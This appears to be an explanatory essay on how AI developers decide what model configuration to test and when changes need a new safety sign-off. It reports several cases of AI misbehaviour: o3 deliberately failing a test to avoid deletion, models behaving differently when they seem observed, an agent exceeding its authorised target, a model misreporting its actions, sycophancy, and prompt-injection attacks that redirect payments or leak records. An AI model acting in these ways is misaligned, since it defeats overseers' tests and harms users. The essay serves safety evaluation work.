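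The inspectors' question, whether the equipment would have failed without the preparation, is easier to answer for a model because the developer can keep the checkpoint from before the training. The developer can then test the checkpoints from before and after training on scenarios like those used in training and on scenarios that look quite different. If misbehaviour falls from 20% to 2% on the similar scenarios but only from 20% to 15% on the different ones, most of the improvement is specific to scenarios like those used in training. Astra refused to take the forbidden shortcut in OpenAI's test, which OpenAI says it did not train on. This is some evidence that Astra learned something more general, although the shortcut may still have looked like a trap.

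### Reasons to expect a small effect

Many models recognise tests but behave much the same anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues on the compliance gap, the difference in how readily a model complies when it seems to be observed and when it does not. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two related studies. Knecht and colleagues found that models' remarks about testing had little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently.

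It may also be appropriate for a model to recognize a test. An implausibly blatant request for help with a crime looks like a test because real criminals seldom write that way, and refusing it is right whoever sent it. Models also appear to be more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If so, the early capability results are more reliable than the rest.

However, a model can also fail a capability test on purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which o3 read in a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. Because the note supplied the motive, the case doesn't show how often a model would do this.

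The sceptical findings are a good reason not to discard every test that a model recognises, but they do not justify assuming that a particular release is unaffected. A sign-off concerns one model, and five of the 25 showed a gap. The effect can also change between versions, as it apparently did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so Heron's developer would have to measure it again for each release candidate by running the same tasks with and without an obvious sign of testing. Telling a 2% rate of misbehaviour from a 4% rate takes about 1,100 runs of each kind. Even then, if Heron also believes that the runs without the sign are tests, the two rates will be nearly equal however it behaves with customers.

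## How to find and test the state that governs safety

Before a developer measures how Heron reacts to being tested, it has to decide which version and configuration of Heron to test. It may have a helpful-only checkpoint, a release candidate, a hosted agent and thousands of customers' copies, and it can't test all of them thoroughly. The right choice depends on the harm, because each harm has a governing state, which is the version and configuration whose properties determine whether that harm can occur. One model can have several governing states.

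A developer can look for them in five steps:

1. Name the harm narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Trace how it would occur, event by event.
3. Find the component whose failure would permit it.
4. Identify the version and configuration in which that component does its work.
5. Test there, under the worst plausible conditions.

This is quick for a relief valve. The harm is a burst pipe and the component is the valve, so the plant needs the as-found test to assess last month's risk and the as-left test to assess next month's.

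Heron takes longer. Suppose the insurer is worried about fraud. It names a specific harm, that Heron pays a claim into an account that does not belong to the claimant, because "Heron behaves unsafely" is too vague to trace. This could happen, for example, if a letter contains a fraudster's hidden instruction to change the bank details. Heron reads the letter, takes the instruction as genuine, changes the details and pays.

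A filter on incoming documents, Heron's training to ignore planted instructions, or a clerk who approves payments might stop this. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to ask which risks the existing guardrails leave uncovered and which would emerge if the guardrails failed. The insurer finds that its filter catches only well-known phrases and that clerks see only payments over £500. For smaller payments, Heron's resistance to planted instructions is the main protection, so that is the component to test.

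This resistance operates in the insurer's own system, which includes its fine-tuned weights, system prompt, harness, memory and payment tool. The developer's release candidate is a different system. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats the system under test as a model, a harness and an environment together, so the insurer should also test with realistic letters and a realistic claims database.

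The worst plausible conditions are those that an opponent could arrange or that could easily arise by accident. A fraudster can send dozens of letters, learn from the ones that fail and copy the insurer's own forms, so the testers should do the same. They should also test the system with a memory that has filled up over months of work. A fraudster who can only send letters can't rewrite the system prompt, so a test that lets him do so would measure the risk from a corrupt employee instead.

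### Why the harness is part of the state

Identifying the governing state by its weights alone can be misleading, because the harness, the software that runs the weights, can also affect how the system performs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of simple games without instructions, in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

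ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to manage long sessions. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before acting, but the gap between them is just as clear at equal effort.

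| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and about 3 points with the Provider Adapter. A tester who studied only the Standard harness would have concluded that limiting Astra's effort limits its ability, which is barely true with the Provider Adapter. The better result also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for the runs at maximum effort.

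OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own comparison with Astra supports OpenAI's explanation.

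ARC Prize publishes Standard harness scores to compare companies' models fairly, and Provider Adapter scores to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. For a sign-off on a dangerous capability, the Provider Adapter score is more relevant, since an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker harness. The puzzles are harmless, so the scores show how much a harness can affect results, but not how dangerous Astra is.

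The harness can also change which requests a model complies with. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 50 plainly harmful chemistry requests, first without a harness and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They made each request three times and counted it as a failure if any of the three answers was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on one request without a harness, 10 in ChemToolAgent, 12 in Biomni and one in STELLA. With the newest model, GPT-6 Luna, none of the five harnesses increased the number of failures on these direct requests.

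Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the increases. They also used another model to judge the answers and did not have chemists check them for correctness. But the weights were the same in each comparison, so the results are good evidence that a refusal rate measured on a bare model may not hold for an agent built on it.

The choice of harness can reverse a comparison between models. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks with a malicious instruction planted in the material they had to handle. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs on the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% on Nanobot. For MiniMax M3, the rates were 31.2% and 26.8%. A company choosing the safer model would pick MiniMax M3 for OpenClaw and GLM-5.2 for Nanobot. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 also pointed out a specific danger in 92.2% of runs, so in at least 46.9% of runs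 it pointed out a danger and the attack still succeeded.

The largest study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), suggests that harness effects are often small on average. It scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two of the three harnesses lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points, partly because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

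However, most of these test items were questions to answer, with no payments to make or files to leak. Large effects in opposite directions also offset each other in the averages. On the same flattery questions, the third harness made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that the harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. GPT-6 Luna's consistent refusals are a counterexample, at least for direct requests.

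### One model offered in four ways

Suppose Heron's developer sells access to a chat service and to an agent with tools and memory, lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and is considering publishing the weights. The table applies the procedure to three harms: misuse by people with ordinary access, theft of the weights, and unauthorised actions by Heron.

| Heron offered as | Harm | Governing state | Result that should decide |
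| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted chat | Misuse | Released weights and filters, by the least protected route open to a user | Success rate of skilled attackers against the complete service |
| Hosted chat | Theft | Weights without filters, in any harness a thief could build | Capability of an unprotected version, and a break-in test of the storage |
| Hosted chat | Unauthorised action | The permissions, since Heron can only write text | A check that it really has no tools or network access |
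| Hosted agent | Misuse | Weights, harness, tools and filters over a long session | Success rate of attackers who spread a harmful task over many steps |
| Hosted agent | Theft | Weights without filters, in any harness a thief could build | Capability of an unprotected version, and a break-in test of the storage |
| Hosted agent | Unauthorised action | Weights, harness, permissions and a memory filled by long use | Rate of overstepping in long, realistic tasks on an isolated copy |
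| Customer fine-tuning | Misuse | The worst weights a customer could produce through the service, with the developer's filters | Success rate of testers who fine-tune Heron as a customer would |
| Customer fine-tuning | Theft | The original or a customer's weights, whichever are more capable | Capability of both without safeguards, and a break-in test of the storage |
| Customer fine-tuning | Unauthorised action | The customer's copy with the customer's own tools and permissions | The customer's test of its own system |
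| Downloadable weights | Misuse | The most dangerous version a capable attacker could make | Capability of an adversarially fine-tuned version |
| Downloadable weights | Theft | Unprotected weights until publication, after which nobody needs to steal them | Capability and break-in tests until publication, then the result for misuse |
| Downloadable weights | Unauthorised action | Each operator's copy, harness and permissions | The operator's test of its own system |

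Assessing the danger from theft requires two results. A break-in test gives some idea of how likely a theft is, and a capability test shows how much harm could follow. Testers should run the capability test on the helpful-only model, in the best harness they can build, because a thief would not be limited to the developer's.

In the chat service, unauthorised action hardly needs a behavioural test. If Heron has no tools, it can't transfer money however badly it behaves, although it could still persuade a user to. Confirming that the service has no tools provides better evidence than watching 1,000 conversations in which nothing happens. Heron's use by the developer's own employees should go through the procedure separately, as a hosted agent.

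The state that governs the agent's safety includes its memory, so testing a newly installed Heron may be a poor way to judge the safety of one that has handled claims since spring.

The developer can't produce every result in the table, because it doesn't control the insurer's fine-tuning data or permissions. It can still publish results for a typical set-up, which would help the insurer decide where to look first.

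### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of other open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This refusal rate describes the wrong state of the model, because a determined attacker would remove the refusals.

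OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports on a version of the larger model that the company fine-tuned adversarially and did not release. OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could raise the model to the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the adversarially fine-tuned version did not reach High in either area.

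Wallace and colleagues compared this version with o3, a model that OpenAI had already placed below High. This version did worse than o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests, although it scored one point higher on one biology test. It did about as well as o3 in outside tests by SecureBio.

OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the adversarially fine-tuned version. The existing models had not had the same fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already do with them, which makes the conclusion somewhat stronger.

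This was the right state to test, and the result is much more relevant to the decision than a refusal rate would have been. The assessment is less independent than one might like, because outside experts reviewed it but did not repeat it. As OpenAI explained that November, few organisations other than the major AI companies have the infrastructure to do so. The experts' recommendations did change the final work. Wallace and colleagues also tested a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as similar in capability to the released one. The finding is a lower bound from 2025, and attackers can keep the weights indefinitely.

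### Ranking components by changing one at a time

A developer who traces a harm is often left with several components that might permit it. The developer can rank them by changing one at a time, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring how much the rate of harm changes.

Suppose the insurer gives its agent 1,000 test letters, each with a planted instruction about a small claim, and the agent makes 20 wrong payments. It makes 31 without the document filter, 17 with the developer's original weights in place of the fine-tuned ones, and 19 with an empty memory. These differences could be due to chance. When the testers delete a line in the system prompt that tells Heron to treat letters as untrusted, it makes 95 wrong payments, which is too large an increase to be chance. The insurer's protection therefore depends heavily on a line of text that anyone with access to the prompt could remove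 by mistake.

This method takes only 11 test runs for ten components, one for the normal set-up and one for each change. It also makes the cause of any difference fairly clear. However, the effect of one component can depend on the others. Suppose the filter and a clerk would each stop every attack that the testers try. Removing either one alone makes no difference, because the other still catches everything. The ranking therefore puts both at zero, even though removing both would let every attack through.

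People who build mathematical models have long had the same difficulty. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes changing one input at a time as the most popular way to check which inputs matter, and gives a geometric proof that the method is inefficient. According to Saltelli (2016), the method leaves 99.75% of possible combinations unexplored in a model with ten inputs.

That figure comes from comparing a cube with the largest ball that fits inside it. If each input can vary over a range, the possible combinations fill the cube, but changing one input at a time from the centre only reaches points inside the ball. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only 0.25% of the cube. Similarly, ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and one-at-a-time testing tries 11 of them.

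### Two harmless changes that do harm together

Suppose the insurer is considering two changes to its agent, Heron. One would let it read claimants' medical records, and the other would let it email people outside the company. Testers send Heron 1,000 letters with a hidden instruction to email a claimant's records to a stranger, and count how many times the records leave the company.

| | Heron can't email outsiders | Heron can email outsiders |
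| --- | --- | --- |
| **Heron can't read the records** | 0 | 0 |
| **Heron can read the records** | 0 | 60 |

One-at-a-time testing covers every cell except the one with 60 leaks. If *p*₀ is the rate with neither change, *p*₁ and *p*₂ the rates with one each, and *p*₁₂ the rate with both, the interaction is

*p*₁₂ − *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₀

which here is 6 percentage points. Adding up the effects of the separate changes would predict no leaks at all.

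An experienced engineer would probably anticipate this interaction, but interactions are harder to spot when each change only makes a failure more likely. Suppose a wrong payment requires two independent failures, each with a probability of 1%, so it happens once in 10,000 letters. One change raises the first probability to 10%, and another does the same to the second. Either change alone raises the rate of wrong payments to one in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 letters would then show none about 37% of the time. Both changes together raise the rate to one in 100.

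*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it by combining what they can do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where parts that each passed their own checks can form an unsafe machine because they rest on incompatible assumptions.

Neither result shows how often this happens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for it in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. They took pairs of updates that nobody had designed to cause harm and ran each agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and for which the updates had not made it less useful.

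Two updates to an agent can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose prompt lists the people who may use the company's bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the list when the agent's memory contains no account. Another adds an account to the memory when Bob isn't on the list. After both updates, Bob can access the account. In a set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) were unsafe together. In a broader set of tasks, the figure was 19 of 1,243 (1.5%).

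Zhang and colleagues also found 18 failures that occurred only when three updates were combined. Each update and each pair was safe, so testing all the pairs would have missed these failures. The experiments used one older open model, and the large difference between 14% and 1.5% suggests that the rate depends mainly on how often the tasks make the two updates interact. But the researchers checked what the agent did in each case, so it is unlikely that many of the failures were random lapses.

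Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten memories, ten prompts or skills, and ten tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or all three groups, and one new memory adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues propose checking a combination just before an action that relies on it takes effect. In their tests, failures remained in at most 1.27% of cases, and 20% to 34% of the actions needed a safety check.

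### When nobody knows the governing state

One fair objection is that the procedure works only for harms that somebody has thought of. Before July 2026, few developers would have listed anything like the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later built a useful test based on that incident, but it knew what to test for only after the harm had occurred. In that test, without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

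Broad testing can find some of these states earlier. Testers vary many settings at once, give the system long and unfamiliar tasks, let experts explore without a script, and read the logs for anything odd. If they find a failure, they can test the components separately to see where it occurs. Singapore AISI gives the example of a data leak that may occur when the system uses a tool or when it writes its answer, and each would need a different fix. The developer then has a named harm and can begin the procedure.

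A few configurations can be enough to vary many settings. For ten components that can each be on or off, six configurations cover all four on-off combinations for every pair. In the first, every component is off. In the other five, each component is on in a different set of three, which is possible because there are ten ways to choose three out of five. Any two components are then both on in at least one configuration, and each is on without the other in at least one.

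Experience with ordinary software suggests that testing combinations of settings would catch many faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of 109 software flaws behind product recalls, and that the most complex flaw depended on four conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, finds a similar pattern in other software, where one or two factors cause most failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. It regards testing all combinations of four to six factors as nearly equivalent to exhaustive testing, because both found the same faults in several studies it reviewed.

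Language models may not follow this pattern as closely. A letter to Heron can contain anything, whereas a setting in ordinary software has a limited number of values. A failure may also occur only some of the time, so each configuration needs more than one run. A safeguard that is on during a test can hide a dangerous pair. Zhang and colleagues also found three-way failures, which is another reason to test more than pairs.

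Broad testing also spreads its trials thinly. Suppose the insurer runs ten trials in each of the 1,024 configurations. If a flaw causes harm 1% of the time when two particular components are on, a quarter of the trials can reveal it, and the insurer should see about 26 failures. If the flaw needs one exact combination of all ten settings, only ten trials can reveal it, and the insurer has about a 10% chance of seeing even one failure. If it ran all 10,240 trials in that configuration, it would see about 100. Broad testing is therefore a good way to find where a harm might arise, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the harm occurs.

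Testers must also be able to recognise the harm when it appears. OpenAI had plenty of results for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, including some from a trial with real users, but nobody was measuring sycophancy.

If the developer can't tell which of two states governs a harm, it should test both. When there isn't time, developers usually test the version with fewer safeguards and assume it is the worst case. This works reasonably well for misuse and theft. It is less reliable for unauthorised action, because a model with no safeguards may have no way to act, while a well-protected agent may have a payment tool. GPT-5.2 also became more willing to answer harmful requests when researchers added a harness, even though they removed no safeguards.

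## Which changes require a new sign-off

If a test covers the system state that governs a harm, its result stays relevant until someone changes that state. Heron's developer may do so every week, through a new system prompt, a filter, more fine-tuning or an extra tool, and can't treat each change as a new product. The developer must decide in advance which changes need new tests and a new sign-off.

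The rules in use rely on four kinds of trigger, often in combination.

| Trigger | A change it would catch | A change it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time, such as six months | A new attack method that makes an unchanged model more dangerous | A faulty update released the day after an assessment |
| Added training compute, such as a doubling | A long new training run | Fine-tuning on 10 examples that removes the model's refusals |
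| Measured capability gain | A jump in hacking skill, whatever caused it | A model that has become less honest but no more capable |
| Type of change, such as a new tool | Permission to make payments, before the model has used it | A routing fault that nobody introduced on purpose |

If a developer reassesses every six months, a change made at a random time goes unexamined for three months on average. But testing more often can make the tests less thorough. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company moved from a three-month interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter interval made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also admits that its last evaluations under the three-month rule finished three days late, and that some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model reason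 step by step. A rushed test can underestimate a model's capabilities so badly that testing more often helps little.

Compute triggers usually count effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods. Three times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase, while OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, used a twofold one. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred smaller steps because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, so the risk could conceivably change within a threefold one. That argument is reasonable for large training runs, but no step size would catch the 10-example fine-tunes described earlier.

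A capability trigger worked in August 2026, when OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes that conclusion to a few days of internal evaluations and to expert assessments. Help Net Security reports that monitoring then covered all of Astra's work with tools, and that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which helps explain why a company would use a trigger instead of applying the rule to every model.

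Whether a change triggers a new sign-off depends on what the developer measures. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before building anything more powerful. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also wouldn't capture gains from a better harness, since a harness doesn't change what the weights predict.

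If a developer lists the types of change that trigger a review, the review doesn't have to wait for a test result and can happen before any harm occurs. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines such a list with other triggers. Its hypothetical developer runs light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools, giving new teams access to it or using it for significant internal operations. METR based the example mainly on the European Union's code of practice and does not present it as its own recommendation.

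### What three companies' policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 company policies, nine of which address how often to evaluate. Three of the best-known policies now differ considerably on what triggers a new evaluation.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, relies mainly on a schedule. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all the models it has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose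 a heightened risk of severe harm.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What restarts the evaluation | The schedule; release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research | A new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold its existing safeguards report doesn't address | An early-warning result near a critical level; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
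| Which version | Each model in the report's scope, with no fixed rule on checkpoint or safeguards | The version planned for deployment, tested with refusals almost absent and the best available harness | The model's capability without mitigations, then the mitigations if it reaches a critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |

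Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's names particular changes to an existing model. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing the weights and adding significant features, if the change means the earlier report no longer reasonably applies. A new tool could therefore restart the process even if the weights stayed the same. But the framework covers only a few kinds of severe harm, so a tool that let Heron misdirect small insurance payments would probably fall outside it.

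Anthropic's policy leaves more to judgement. Once the company determines that an internal model has crossed the policy's threshold, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and employees may already be using the model. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

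None of these rules seems well suited to a regression like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reported its actions less accurately than its predecessor did. Anthropic's rule for internal models might cover it, because that rule mentions misalignment risk, but its rule for public releases mentions only greater capability. OpenAI caught the regression because it ran alignment tests on the new version anyway. Its practice, including the safety reviews it now requires at each stage, is stricter than its framework on this point. This is good for safety but makes it harder for outsiders to know what the company has committed to.

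OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a second document, written for the company's legal duties in California and Europe. It covers released models and some internal ones where the concern is that a model might circumvent human oversight. An update to an OpenAI model may therefore need checking against two frameworks.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Company policies mostly allow training to continue unless something stops it.

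Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Test results are evidence within the argument. For example, to support a claim that a training run can't harm outsiders, Heron's developer might argue that the run has no internet connection, cite attempts to break out of the sandbox, and explain how staff would notice and stop an escape. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring complexity that aircraft and reactor builders don't face.

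Several senior people should review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and for responding to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. A run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

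The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend tracking whether a model recognises tests and setting levels that would block further progress.

A veto held by several people is stronger than one held by a single person, although here they all work for the company. A bigger difficulty is that the model changes throughout the training run, so a safety case can be out of date within days. It therefore has to include a forecast of what further training could add, as a safety buffer does, and a date or test result at which the safety case expires.

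The guidelines also recommend tracking what a misaligned model has been used for, such as writing training data or grading other models. If Heron turned out to have been cheating, and an earlier copy of it had graded its successor's answers during training, the developer would have reason to reopen the successor's sign-off even though the successor hadn't changed. None of the other rules described here would reopen a sign-off for this reason.

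By November 18, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, changes that it said slowed its releases.

### European rules on modified systems and models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules, with different triggers, for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them.

The rules for systems depend on the type of change. Before a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, goes into service, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification, even if the system stays with its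 current customer. A system that keeps learning in service doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented.

This is a sensible test, because it depends on a change's effect on compliance rather than its size. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products. Many consequential systems will also fall outside the high-risk category. The list includes pricing a person's life or health insurance but not paying claims, so the insurer could give its claims agent any number of new powers without triggering Article 43(4), unless it also began using Heron for a listed purpose.

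The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose Heron took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A third of that is 10²⁶. Training uses roughly six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word), so if Heron has a trillion weights and the insurer fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of claims letters, the total is

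6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

The insurer would need to do about 170,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Such a high threshold spares small companies from duties they could hardly carry out, since they don't know how the original model was trained. But it is based on how much training a modification takes, and the fine-tuning experiments showed that very little training can remove a model's safeguards. If the threshold were used to trigger new safety tests, it would miss nearly all the changes that ordinary customers make.

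The original developer of a model must assess its risks throughout the model's life if it is one of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. METR quotes the Commission's view that a model's life begins with its first large training run, and that it remains the same model whatever the provider later does to it. The existing duty therefore covers a 10-example fine-tune by Heron's developer, but the insurer would take on no new duty under these rules by doing the same fine-tune.

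Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, a developer carries out a full assessment before releasing a model and whenever the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or access to tools change materially. If the change is deliberate, the developer has to finish the assessment before releasing it. The developer also reassesses its most capable released model at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

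To use this last exemption, the developer compares the new version with a reference model that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the code. The developer must have no reason to expect the new version to cause harm in materially different ways. The new version must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on suitable light benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference in the model, its safeguards or its access to tools that could foreseeably raise the risk. If the new version qualifies, the developer can skip the six-month reassessment and independent external evaluation.

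The exemption applies to each risk separately. A version of Heron with a new email tool might be exempt from a new sign-off for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, which seems right. The exemption's weak point is that it depends on what the developer knows. A version that scores the same on the benchmarks but has become more likely to exceed its instructions could be exempt, because a developer that runs only light tests may never learn of the difference.

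### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

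The law lets large developers define "substantially modified." Each must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require disclosure. A company can choose a definition that suits its products, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. The developer must disclose the assessments it made under its own framework, which can embarrass a careless company, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to release the system.

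Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. If only employees used an updated Heron, its developer would cover it in this summary and would not need a transparency report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its duties concerning modified models were not yet in force in December 2026. Lawmakers amended the act to follow California's approach, and the two laws now use similar triggers. Neither is likely to apply to the insurer, which hasn't trained a frontier model.

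### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with AI in medical devices. Software that detects strokes on brain scans may improve with retraining, but FDA review of each update could delay its release by months. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

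The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes specifically enough for the manufacturer to test each one. "Improve accuracy" would be too vague, but "retrain the detection model on images from two further makes of scanner" might be acceptable.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. It sets acceptance criteria in advance. The stroke software might have to detect at least 92% of strokes on images that nobody used for training, with no drop for any make of scanner already supported.
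3. The impact assessment compares the modified device with the unmodified one and sets out the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how one change affects the others, and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

If an update fails its criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. It also can't add a criterion afterwards that the update passes, because a significant change to the plan normally needs its own review. Updates must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for stroke software can't cover an update that makes it detect tumours.

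The method lets people settle most disagreements before they have any results. But it suits changes that a manufacturer can foresee, and general-purpose models often change in ways that nobody planned a year earlier. It is also much easier to set criteria for a measurable diagnosis in a patient group than for an agent's open-ended work. Heron's developer could write a good plan for adding languages to a document filter, but would struggle to write one for making the agent better at long tasks.

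### When a nuclear plant can make a change without approval

The FDA's plan lists the changes a manufacturer may make, while the nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets a plant make any change that doesn't have certain effects. The plant starts from its safety analysis report, which describes the facility, the accidents it might have and why it would survive them. If a proposed change affects something in that report, engineers evaluate the change in writing.

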